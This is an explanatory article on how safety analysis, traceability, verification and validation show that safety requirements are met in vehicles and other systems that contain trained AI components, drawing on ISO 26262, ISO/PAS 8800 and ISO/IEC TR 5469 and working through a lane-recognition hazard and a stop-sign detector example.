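# How safety analysis shows that safety requirements are met in systems containing AI

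## What does it mean to show that a safety requirement has been implemented?

Safety engineering means finding out how a technical system could hurt people and keeping that risk acceptably low. Engineers follow roughly the same sequence of steps for aircraft, medical devices, factory machines and cars. They first look for hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to harm. They then write safety requirements to prevent or limit the harm, design and build the system, and gather evidence that it meets those requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out eight such steps, from hazard analysis through testing to maintenance and certification.

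The order stays the same when one part of the system is a trained model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote, but checking the result is harder. For an ordinary component, engineers write down what it has to do and compare the code with that description. For a trained model, as the National Academies point out, the training examples serve as the specification, which always has gaps because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers also cannot tell from the model's millions of numerical weights whether it will recognise a lane marking in the rain.

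To show that a safety requirement has been implemented, a developer needs a series of recorded links from the possible harm to a test result and back, which engineers call traceability, and a reason to trust each link. A written requirement and a model that seems to work are not enough.

### From a hazard to a test result

Some cars let the driver take both hands off the steering wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. The conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). Software uses camera images and other sensor data to estimate whether the car is inside its ODD, and permits hands-off steering only if its confidence is high enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the hazard that arises when the software wrongly places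 the car inside the ODD. The function engages, and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road where they still need to steer. A developer could continue from that hazard as follows.

1. Hazard: hands-off steering is active on a road that the function cannot handle.
2. Safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle: hands-off steering shall not be active outside the ODD.
3. System requirement: the function shall stay off unless the camera software finds clear lane markings on both sides and the map shows a divided highway.
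4. Requirement on the AI component: on roads without usable markings, the lane recogniser shall report clear markings in no more than a stated share of cases, at night and in rain as well as in daylight.
5. Data requirement: the training and test data shall contain a stated number of correctly labelled road stretches with worn, missing or misleading markings, in each of those conditions.
6. Trained model: the network that comes out of training on these data, which the team then runs on test data it held back.
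7. Integrated system: the same network inside a vehicle, with its camera, computer, map and driver display.
8. Test result: the number of times the vehicle offered hands-off steering on test stretches where it should have refused.

A derived safety requirement is one that engineers obtain from a hazard or from a higher-level requirement. Each derivation needs a justification. For example, the permitted share of false reports depends on how many of them the map check will catch, and there have to be enough road stretches to measure that share. Evidence is also needed at more than one level. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes, the main functional-safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, requires written safety requirements and test evidence for individual software components, so a good result from the finished vehicle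 does not replace them.

The word "AI" can refer to a system, a component or a model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the vocabulary of ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles. An AI system is the element that delivers an AI-based function, here the whole lane recogniser. It contains one or more AI components, some of which may be ordinary code, such as a routine that crops and brightens each camera image. The AI model is the component that makes the inferences, here the neural network. The distinction determines what evidence engineers need. They can inspect and test the cropping routine under the established rules for software, even though it is part of an AI system, but the network needs additional methods.

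Data requirements are in one sense the easiest link to check. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives examples with exact pass and fail criteria. One requires at least 10,000 images for training and development, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails because 1,500 were not annotated. Another requires labelled pedestrians who are no more than 70 percent hidden by other objects. A pedestrian who is 70.0 percent hidden passes, one who is 70.1 percent hidden fails, and one recorded as 70.0 percent hidden also fails if the annotators measured it wrongly.

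However, a dataset can pass both checks and still be unsuitable. Ten thousand fully annotated images would satisfy the count even if they all showed sunny afternoons. A dataset that meets the 70 percent limit contains no pedestrian who is 80 percent hidden behind a parked van, though such a pedestrian may be about to step into the road. To guard against the first problem, Abbaspour and colleagues have reviewers trace the image-count requirement back to the requirements on the AI system and judge whether 10,000 images are enough for the ODD. This review assesses the requirement itself, while counting the images only shows whether the dataset meets it.

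### Three questions, three activities

People who say that a system "meets its safety requirements" often confuse three claims: that the requirements are sufficient, that the built system meets them, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each can be true while the others are false, and engineers support each with a different activity.

Safety analysis is the main way to determine whether the requirements are sufficient. It is a systematic search for ways safety requirements could be violated, the causes, and measures against them. In the hands-off example, an analyst might notice that the map could be a year old and still show a divided highway where roadworks now send oncoming traffic down the same carriageway. The hazard would then occur even if the lane recogniser identified the markings correctly, so the list needs another requirement, perhaps on the age of the map.

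Showing that a system meets its requirements is called verification. ISO/PAS 8800, as reported by Abbaspour and colleagues, defines it as confirming through objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. Reviewers read documents and code, testers run the component and the vehicle, and sometimes mathematicians prove that a property holds. According to the National Academies, existing formal methods can certify robustness only against narrow classes of manipulated input and do not scale to large, deep networks, so verifying these networks depends on testing. Testers measure error rates, check that the test cases cover the ODD, and look for signs that the model learned an accidental cue, as one classifier did when it used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

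Validation examines the complete system in its intended use to determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the National Academies, verification checks whether the system was built correctly, while validation checks whether it was the right system to build. For a vehicle, the developer first chooses a criterion for the remaining risk, such as that the automated function be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, the developer then breaks this criterion down into measurable targets for classes of scenario and tests against them in simulation, on a track and on the road. Validation can also reveal that the safety analysis missed a requirement, for example if a car meets every requirement and still behaves dangerously at roadworks.

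*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the ISO/PAS 8800 framework assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and other figures that a test team can check on the AI component. It also argues that the existing standards provide no such conversion for Level 3 automation, in which the driver may stop watching the road until the car requests a takeover. If that is right, a lane recogniser could meet its permitted error rate without anyone having shown that this rate keeps the vehicle's risk acceptable.

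The three activities exchange results throughout development. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, analysed a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The study produced 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional safety requirements, and used the same analysis to draw up possible test scenarios. These results are not evidence that any particular car meets any of the requirements, because somebody first has to run the scenarios on a car.

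Safety analysis identifies how a requirement could be violated, so engineers know what they have to prevent and test. Tests, reviews and proofs provide the evidence that the system meets the requirement. Suppose an analyst finds that low sun on a wet road could make a vehicle's model mistake a seam of tar for a painted line. Recording this finding does not change the model or show how often the mistake occurs. The team has to add such scenes to the training data or block activation when the camera detects glare, and then measure what the vehicle does on wet roads at sunset. Testing also depends on the analysis, because a thousand passed tests are weak evidence if nobody identified low sun as a condition to include.

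Test results also feed back into the safety analysis. When a test reveals an error in the AI system, Skoglund and colleagues have the team estimate its effect on safety, look for the root cause and choose a measure against it. The cause may lie in the model, the dataset or a badly written requirement, and retraining would not fix the requirement. Sometimes the AI system cannot meet the requirement because suitable data is lacking or the model does not generalise well enough to new conditions. The engineers responsible for the surrounding system then have to compensate, which they can do by narrowing the permitted operating conditions, adding a different type of sensor or building in redundancy.

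### Broken parts, mistakes and limits

An analyst looks for three kinds of cause, any of which can produce the same false report of a clear lane marking.

A random hardware fault is a physical failure that occurs at an unpredictable time. For example, a memory cell in the camera's computer might stick at 1 and corrupt the images that reach the network. Skoglund and colleagues explain that engineers imitate such faults in the laboratory by forcing a bit permanently to 0 or 1, or by inverting it to mimic a temporary disturbance, such as one caused by a particle of radiation.

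A systematic fault is a mistake in design or development. For example, a programmer might enter the wrong lens correction, causing the software to shift every image sideways before the network receives it. Every car with that software version would have the defect, and replacing the computer with an identical one would not fix it.

A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour even though nothing is broken. For example, the camera and processor work and the code does what its author intended, but the network mistakes the tar seam for a painted line because few of its training images showed low sun on wet asphalt. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the limit into unsafe behaviour. A specification is insufficient if, for instance, nobody decided what the function should do where old and new markings overlap.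 ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers functional insufficiencies and mentions that they matter particularly for machine learning.

The line between mistakes and limits is blurred. ISO concedes in the same standard that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they call for different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, whereas an insufficiency is a defect in the intended function or in how well the system can perform it. A batch of wrongly labelled training images is hard to classify, because a mistake in the process produces a model with a limit. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) offers a practical way to divide errors by location, separating those that certain inputs trigger in the model itself from those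 caused by hardware or software faults in the platform that runs it.

Because malfunctions and insufficiencies are analysed separately, a team that considers only malfunctions may stop too early. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation of hands-off driving by the usual method for malfunctions, which weighs the severity of possible injuries, the frequency of the situation and the driver's ability to keep control. Since the driver of such a car remains responsible for it, they put the hazard in the lowest category, "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. When they analysed insufficiencies, however, they found a hazard that could cause life-threatening injuries, so they had to assess the remaining risk. For the sake of the example, they assumed that this risk was too high. The example shows that the two analyses can lead to different conclusions about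 the same function, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Four directions of search

Engineers have several established methods for finding such causes, and the methods differ most plainly in where the search begins.

- In fault tree analysis (FTA), they work backwards from one unwanted event, such as hands-off steering on an unsuitable road, to the combinations of causes that could produce it.
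- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they work forwards from each way in which a part or a process step can fail, such as a mislabelled batch of images, to its effects on the vehicle.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they begin in the middle, at a function or a flow of data, apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to it, and follow each deviation outwards to its causes and consequences.
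- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they move from the hazards down through a model of who or what controls what, looking for control actions that would be unsafe and for the reasons why someone or something might take them.

Each method's starting point limits what it can find. A fault tree needs a named event at its top, so it cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of, and an FMEA can miss harm that arises only when several failures interact. For datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using HAZOP and STPA early on to discover hazards, and FTA and FMEA for the detailed checking.

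## What do safety standards ask for when a component is trained instead of programmed?

Safety standards require developers to record the links from hazards to test results and to carry out analyses such as FMEA. Most of these standards were written on the assumption that the component would be hardware or a program written by a person. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries usually cited as TR 5469, notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. A developer who puts a trained model into a safety function therefore has to know which parts of the older standards still work, and what the committees have since written for the parts that do not.

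### From a requirement to a line of code

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars. The central concept in IEC 61508 is the safety function, which keeps equipment in a safe state when a particular dangerous event threatens. For example, a light curtain in a factory might stop a metal press when a hand crosses the beam. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, engineers worried mostly about random failures when they built safety functions purely from hardware, but turned their attention to systematic failures once they used software.

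Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from experience with thousands of others, but they have no comparable failure rate for a mistake in a new program. The standards therefore regulate how people write and check software, and they require stricter methods where the risk is higher. ISO 26262 rates the risk with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a hazard gets ASIL D if the situation is common, the driver can hardly control it and the people involved may not survive. Moving down one class on any of the three scales lowers the result by one level, until only ordinary quality management remains. For example, unintended airbag deployment is ASIL D and failed brake lights are ASIL B. Every requirement that engineers derive from a hazard gets the same level as the hazard.

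Developers then follow the V-model. On the way down the V, they refine the requirements into a software architecture, then into individual units, then into code. On the way up, they test the units against their designs, the assembled software against the architecture, and the system against the requirements. Suppose a car must not offer automated parking while a door is open. A designer assigns this rule to a software unit, a programmer writes a condition that reads the door switches and withholds the offer, and a tester opens each door in turn. A reviewer can point to the condition and name the requirement it implements. A reviewer can also start from the code, where a condition that matches no requirement is either unnecessary or a sign that somebody forgot to write the requirement down. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, also requires links in both directions between requirements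 and source code.

All this depends on an assumption in ISO 26262 that developers specify a component's behaviour completely and can verify each refinement against the description it refines. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies this assumption and adds that aerospace practice relies on it too.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A neural network consists of a program that performs arithmetic and a large set of numbers that the arithmetic uses. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged national edition of TR 5469, compares the program to a software library because it contains little knowledge of the application's purpose. That knowledge is in the numbers. The same program could run a network that recognises stop signs and one that recognises cats, so reviewing the program,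 however thoroughly, can't show whether the network recognises stop signs. The reviewer can't point to anything in the network comparable to the door condition.

Salay and colleagues measured how much of ISO 26262 this affects. They studied the 2011 edition, whose software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual units, and states how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. They then asked whether each unit-level technique could be applied to a trained model. Testing with values at the edge of the permitted range carries over unchanged, because the tester does not need to know what is inside the unit. So does deliberately injecting faults, since an engineer can cut connections in a network or alter its weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, would need adapting, because nobody can read a network that way. About 40 percent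 of the unit-level techniques, such as a ban on using one variable name for several purposes, have no counterpart in a network. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over belonged to the lower ASILs, so the standard offered the least help for the most safety-critical components.

The count is one team's judgement about an edition that ISO replaced in 2018, and the exact percentage matters less than the reasons behind it. One reason is that a dataset, which inevitably has gaps, partly replaces the specification. Training a model on that dataset does not verify anything, because training fits the model to the examples as closely as possible. Good results on those examples are therefore expected, even if the examples do not cover the hazard.

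A better specification helps only up to a point, because nobody can state rules that separate all pedestrians from everything else a camera might see. Salay and colleagues suggest that this is why developers need machine learning for such tasks. Partial rules are still useful. For example, if every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, software can reject any supposed pedestrian who is taller.

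The remaining difficulty is that a trained model's performance is statistical. If the door condition fails a test, the programmer corrects the defect, but a sign detector that misses one sign in a thousand may be within the permitted rate, and engineers have to design the rest of the car on the assumption that it will miss signs again. A detector that errs on 10 of 1,000 test images has a measured error rate of 1 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent, and this range holds only if the test images resemble what the car encounters on the road. Retraining, even with the same data, can also produce quite different weights, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

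Salay and colleagues observe that developers can still trace the requirement to recognise pedestrians up to the hazard, write detailed data requirements, and check the collected data against them. But developers cannot verify the step from the data to the weights by inspection, so they have to rely on tests of the finished model and on measures around it.

Salay and colleagues also argued that machine learning introduces new faults but no new kind of failure. A defect in the training set or the learning algorithm can only raise the error rate, so it appears as a wrong output for some input, like most software failures, and existing failure analysis applies. This is true of what the surrounding system receives, but it is of limited help to an analyst. Choosing a safety measure requires knowing which inputs produce the error and why, and the label "wrong output" does not distinguish between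 causes.

Their recommendations came from the same diagnosis. They wanted ISO 26262 to state what each technique is meant to achieve, so that developers could achieve it by other means. For high ASILs, they doubted that more or better data alone would lower the error rate enough, so they called for fault tolerance. For instance, a system could use two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treat a disagreement between them as a sign of possible error. They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because these have no separate lane detection or path planning to which engineers could assign a requirement.

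### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

In December 2024, ISO published a companion to ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), rather than rewriting ISO 26262 around trained models. The companion applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning, but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. Salay and colleagues had raised both issues seven years earlier.

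The document adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, such as a corrupted memory cell, and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. Salay and colleagues had pointed to the need to go beyond ISO 26262, which defines a hazard by malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who stops watching the road because the steering assistant usually works well can come to harm without any malfunction.

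ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance. That unit falls outside ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 applies if engineers can foresee assigning a safety requirement to the AI, either because the AI performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism for something else.

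Hazard and risk analysis of the whole vehicle is outside its scope. The vehicle team does that work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under a specific document such as ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving, and hands the resulting requirements to the AI team. If the vehicle team overlooks a hazard, the AI team can meet every requirement it received and the car will still be dangerous.

ISO acknowledges that it could not write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too quickly. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project, a structured case with evidence that the AI system is acceptably safe in its stated context. This gives them more freedom than a list of recommended techniques would, and leaves more for the assessor to judge.

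The document sets out a cause-and-effect chain to organise the search for causes, with classes of root cause and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. It distinguishes insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements, any of which can make the vehicle behave dangerously. For example, a stop-sign detector might miss a sign half covered by snow because its training set contains too few images of such signs. The shortage of images is the root cause, the missed sign is the insufficient output, and the effect is that the car drives into the junction. Separating these stages helps engineers choose where to intervene. They can collect more images of snowy signs, set a limit on missed signs and measure the detector against it, or have the car check the detector's output against a map.

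### Separate clauses for requirements, measures, tests and analysis

Clause 9 covers how engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system. For the sign detector, they define which signs, distances and weather it has to handle, which wrong outputs to restrict, and which measurement and threshold will decide whether it passes. Abbaspour and colleagues work through a derivation for hands-off driving and list the sources of such requirements. These include the safety requirements from the vehicle team, the results of safety analysis and any insufficiencies found in operation, so engineers return to this clause repeatedly.

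In clause 10, developers choose the AI technology and the measures that will help it meet the requirements. These measures can be architectural, such as a second detector that uses another sensor, or part of development, such as a training method that makes the detector less likely to miss signs that are partly hidden. Clause 11 covers data and includes a safety analysis of the dataset.

Under Clause 12, which covers evidence, testers examine the AI component, integrate it and test the AI system, partly in simulation and partly with physical equipment. They then carry out what ISO calls AI system safety validation. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, this means confirming that the AI system's safety requirements achieve their purpose once it is part of the larger system, which is narrower than what validation usually means in safety engineering.

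Clause 13 is devoted to safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this as looking for errors that could violate the AI safety requirements, their causes, and measures against them. The results also help verification by leading to new or more precise requirements for data, design and test procedures. The recommended methods include the four from the previous section, as well as event trees, which trace the possible consequences of one initiating event, and Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one condition depends on others.

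If the analysis of the sign detector identifies the half-covered signs as a problem, the team can write a requirement for partly covered signs under clause 9, add the map comparison under clause 10, and include snowy signs in the tests under clause 12. Clause 13 also provides for analysis based on test results.

ISO/PAS 8800 also partly replaces the broken link to code. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it emphasises a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. An assessor can then ask which images serve the requirement about partly covered signs and, for any group of images, why the team collected it. This link is weaker than one from a requirement to the line of code that carries it out, because the images only show what the developers wanted the model to learn. Clause 12 covers whether the model learned it.

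The clauses are general, but *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies them to a learned object detector.

### Classifying AI by its use and its technology

TR 5469 is broader because it has to suit factories and medical equipment as well as cars. It classifies each use of AI by how directly the AI affects a safety function and how far existing standards can be applied to the technology. ISO/IEC offer the scheme as an example.

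| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, can make its decisions automatically | A network stops a robot arm when a person comes near |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, cannot make its decisions automatically | A network diagnoses wear in the robot's brake |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An offline tool helps design the stopping function |
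| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | An offline tool helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner changes how often the robot has to stop for people |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A network counts finished parts on an isolated computer |

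The technology classes run from I to III. For Class I, developers can apply existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify methods for the rest. For Class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods. A single component can contain technology from several classes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the C++ libraries beneath a neural network belong in Class I because developers can review them in the usual way, while the deep-learning model itself more likely belongs in Class II or III.

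For Class III technology at levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods when they published the report. At level D, developers can apply the existing risk-reduction concepts to any class, because the separation protects the safety function. A team that cannot justify its model can therefore redesign the system so that safety no longer depends on the model. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D, because continued learning could change the behaviour the team tested.

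The classification is weakest at the boundary between Class II and Class III. A technology belongs in Class II if developers can find methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. When developers and their assessor disagree, it is usually about whether the developers have found such methods, and the classification can only record how they resolve this. For Class II, TR 5469 suggests dividing the work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, then methods to achieve them, then criteria for accepting the result. Unlike the V-model for programmed software, this process treats data separately. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the levels and classes, although ISO remarks that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technologies and that these correspond to Class I.

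### Which documents bind anyone

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but they become binding when a law, regulator or contract refers to them. A company that claims conformity has to meet their requirements. A technical report such as TR 5469 provides information and contains no requirements. The documents written specifically for AI are less settled than the older standards.

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, on the subject of TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional-safety standards. Part 2 is guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

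ISO/PAS 8800 is still available, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publication. ISO has abandoned two proposals to revise it as a specification of the same kind and plans a series of full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which ISO proposed in March 2026, covers general requirements for any AI technology and leaves methods such as machine learning to later parts. By early October 2026, ISO had added this part and a first part on vocabulary to its work programme. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 today can expect its structure to change before cars now in development go out of production.

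Aviation has no published counterpart yet. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, began with a statement of concerns about the existing standards in December 2020. Its draft ED-324, which the American engineering society SAE will issue as ARP6983, covers how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The EUROCAE working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists 31 December 2026 as the target publication date. Reports with use cases and supporting information should follow in June 2027, so the first readers may have to interpret ED-324 without them. The group is preparing a separate gap analysis for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, released its own proposals on AI trustworthiness for public comment in November 2025.

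| Document | Field | Status in October 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Published standard | Voluntary, with requirements for those who claim conformity |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published standards | As for IEC 61508 |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Published | Regulators accept it as a way to show compliance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published, due for revision | Voluntary, with requirements for those who claim conformity |
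| ISO 8800 series | AI in road vehicles | Early project | None yet |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Published report | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety in general | In development, part 3 a committee draft in April | None yet |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft | None yet |
| EASA proposals | AI in aviation | Issued for comment in November 2025 | None as proposals |

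## How is a hazard turned into requirements that an AI component can be tested against?

A vehicle team can require that a car stop at stop signs, but the people testing the camera software need to know how many signs it may miss, at what distance and in what weather. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves those figures to each developer. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, chooses some for a traffic-sign detector and traces them from the vehicle down to the training images. The example covers one pass through a process that developers would normally repeat, and the figures do not come from a production car, but they are specific enough to check whether meeting each requirement would ensure that the one above it is met.

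In the example, ordinary code first cleans up each camera frame and rejects unusable ones. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. The car collects the results in a database of nearby objects, which the decision software uses to choose when to brake.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI component: detection | Correct detection, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 m |
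| AI component: false detection | No detection where there is no stop sign, with a limit of 99% per frame |
| AI component: position | Stop signs located within 1.2 m of their true position |
| Model: performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model: robustness | The same score over stated ranges of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage |
| Data | Representative images, UK signs only, boxes that contain the whole sign, equal numbers per type of sign, every viable combination of conditions |

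### From missed signs to missed frames

The vehicle team first decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles it can accept. Dividing this by the number of signs a car passes in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins does not set either number. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect then specifies how many detections the decision software needs before it acts. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's speed and its braking on a poor surface. For example, a car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 80 metres to stop from 79 km/h.

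Whether detecting stop signs in 95 percent of frames is enough depends on whether the misses cluster. Suppose a car has five frames in which to detect a sign and needs to detect it in only one. If errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all five is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 percent. But successive frames show the same sign in the same light, so a model that misses a snow-covered sign once will probably miss it again. If a miss follows a miss 90 percent of the time, the chance of missing all five is 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3 percent, and if errors are fully correlated, it is 5 percent. A car that meets the 95 percent requirement and passes 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles would therefore miss about one sign in 32 million miles if errors are independent, but five in every 1,000 miles if they are fully correlated.

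The average also does not show where the misses occur. At a steady speed, a detector that misses every sign for the first 4 of the 80 metres and then recognises it without fail has the same 5% average miss rate as one that misses one sign in twenty completely. To exclude the second detector, the team would need a requirement per sign, such as a minimum number of detections before the car reaches its braking distance, to be met in all but a stated share of approaches.

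The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that it must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 percent of such frames. It could also mean that it must not report a false sign with more than 99 percent confidence, which would allow any number of false signs at 98 percent confidence. The first reading is probably the intended one, since the requirement is a counterpart to the one on missed signs.

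Even then, a camera that takes ten frames a second could produce 360 false stop signs an hour. Braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, so the decision software would have to wait for several detections in a row. If errors were independent from frame to frame, waiting for three detections would reduce the false alarms to about one every 28 hours. It would not prevent false alarms from an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in every frame. The car also travels about 2 metres per frame at 79 km/h while the software waits. The team therefore has to set the limits for missed and false signs together with the rule for combining frames.

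### What a single score can hide

The position limit of 1.2 metres keeps the car from responding to a sign meant for other traffic, such as vehicles leaving a motorway. Hawkins combines this limit with the limits on missed and false signs in a single score for the model, mean average precision.

Calculating the score starts with comparing the box a person drew around the sign in the test image with the box the model drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the model's box is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers count a detection as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The use case does not give a threshold, and the box in this example would count as correct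 at 0.5 but as an error at 0.75.

Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. The model attaches a confidence to each detection. If the software accepts less confident detections, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off. A tester sorts the detections by confidence, calculates precision p and recall r after each one, and takes the area under the resulting curve:

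AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over the types of object, and sometimes over several IoU thresholds as well.

A model can reach an average precision (AP) of 0.90 and still fail the requirement to detect stop signs in 95 percent of frames. Suppose it finds 90 percent of stop signs, never reports a false one, and misses the rest at every confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 after that, so its AP is 0.90.

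Precision also depends on the share of test images that contain a stop sign. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of stop signs and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of frames without one. About 99 percent of its detections are correct if half the test frames contain a stop sign, but only about 9 percent are correct if one frame in a thousand does, as might be the case on the road. Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data in the same way as the training data, but the requirement does not specify this share.

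Averaging over types of sign would make the problem worse. The detector in the use case distinguishes 43 types. If its AP were 0.92 for 42 of them and 0.10 for stop signs, the mean would still be 0.90. The requirement avoids this only if "in detecting a stop sign" means that the team calculates AP for stop signs alone.

Of the three limits, the one on position is the hardest to check from the score. Suppose a sign 80 metres away fills a box 20 pixels across, and the model draws a box 21 pixels across around the same centre. The IoU is 0.91, which would pass at any usual threshold. But if the software estimates distance from the size of the box, it places the sign about 76 metres away, an error more than three times the permitted 1.2 metres.

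Hawkins recognises that someone has to justify the threshold, and proposes showing that a box that violates the score also violates the distance limit. This would show that the score does not reject boxes with an acceptable position. The safety argument must show the converse, that every box with an unacceptable position fails the score, and the 21-pixel box is a counterexample. It would be safer to keep the limits on missed signs, false signs and position as separate pass criteria, measure them at the confidence threshold the car will use, and reserve mAP for comparing candidate models.

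Separate rates still count every missed object equally. *EPSM* (2025) warns that detectors with high precision and recall may still make errors that lead to severe accidents, and proposes a score based on the potential risk of errors in object and lane detection. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible. It defines those zones using responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles. The paper adds that a good score does not guarantee a safe system, because the metric covers only perception.

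### From weather conditions to images

The robustness requirement extends the score of 0.90 to four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. It doesn't specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in every condition or on average. An average can hide dangerously poor performance in one condition. If heavy fog makes up 5 percent of the test frames, a detector that finds half the signs there and 97.5 percent elsewhere still finds 95 percent overall.

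The levels need definitions. Rain and fog are rated "none", "low", "med" or "high", but these ratings are not tied to a rainfall rate or to visibility in metres. In the use case's test, the chosen model maintained its score with artificial haze at settings up to 0.5, but the requirement does not specify which level of fog that setting represents. The requirement covers signs that are up to 50 percent obscured, so it excludes a sign that is 60 percent covered by snow. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the AI team reports such limits to the vehicle team, which might then restrict driving in those conditions.

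The team then derives data requirements from the model requirements. The data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and data can fall short on each in a different way.

One relevance requirement is that the images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera. Hawkins accepts images from a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution, but another reviewer could reject them under the same requirement. Another relevance requirement is that the images show only UK road signs. The example images come from Germany, so the team removes those showing signs that do not apply in the UK, but this does not add British signs that are missing from German roads.

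To be accurate, the box a labeller draws has to contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. A box around the entire image would satisfy this, so the requirement also has to limit the box's size, since testers measure the model's boxes against the labelled ones.

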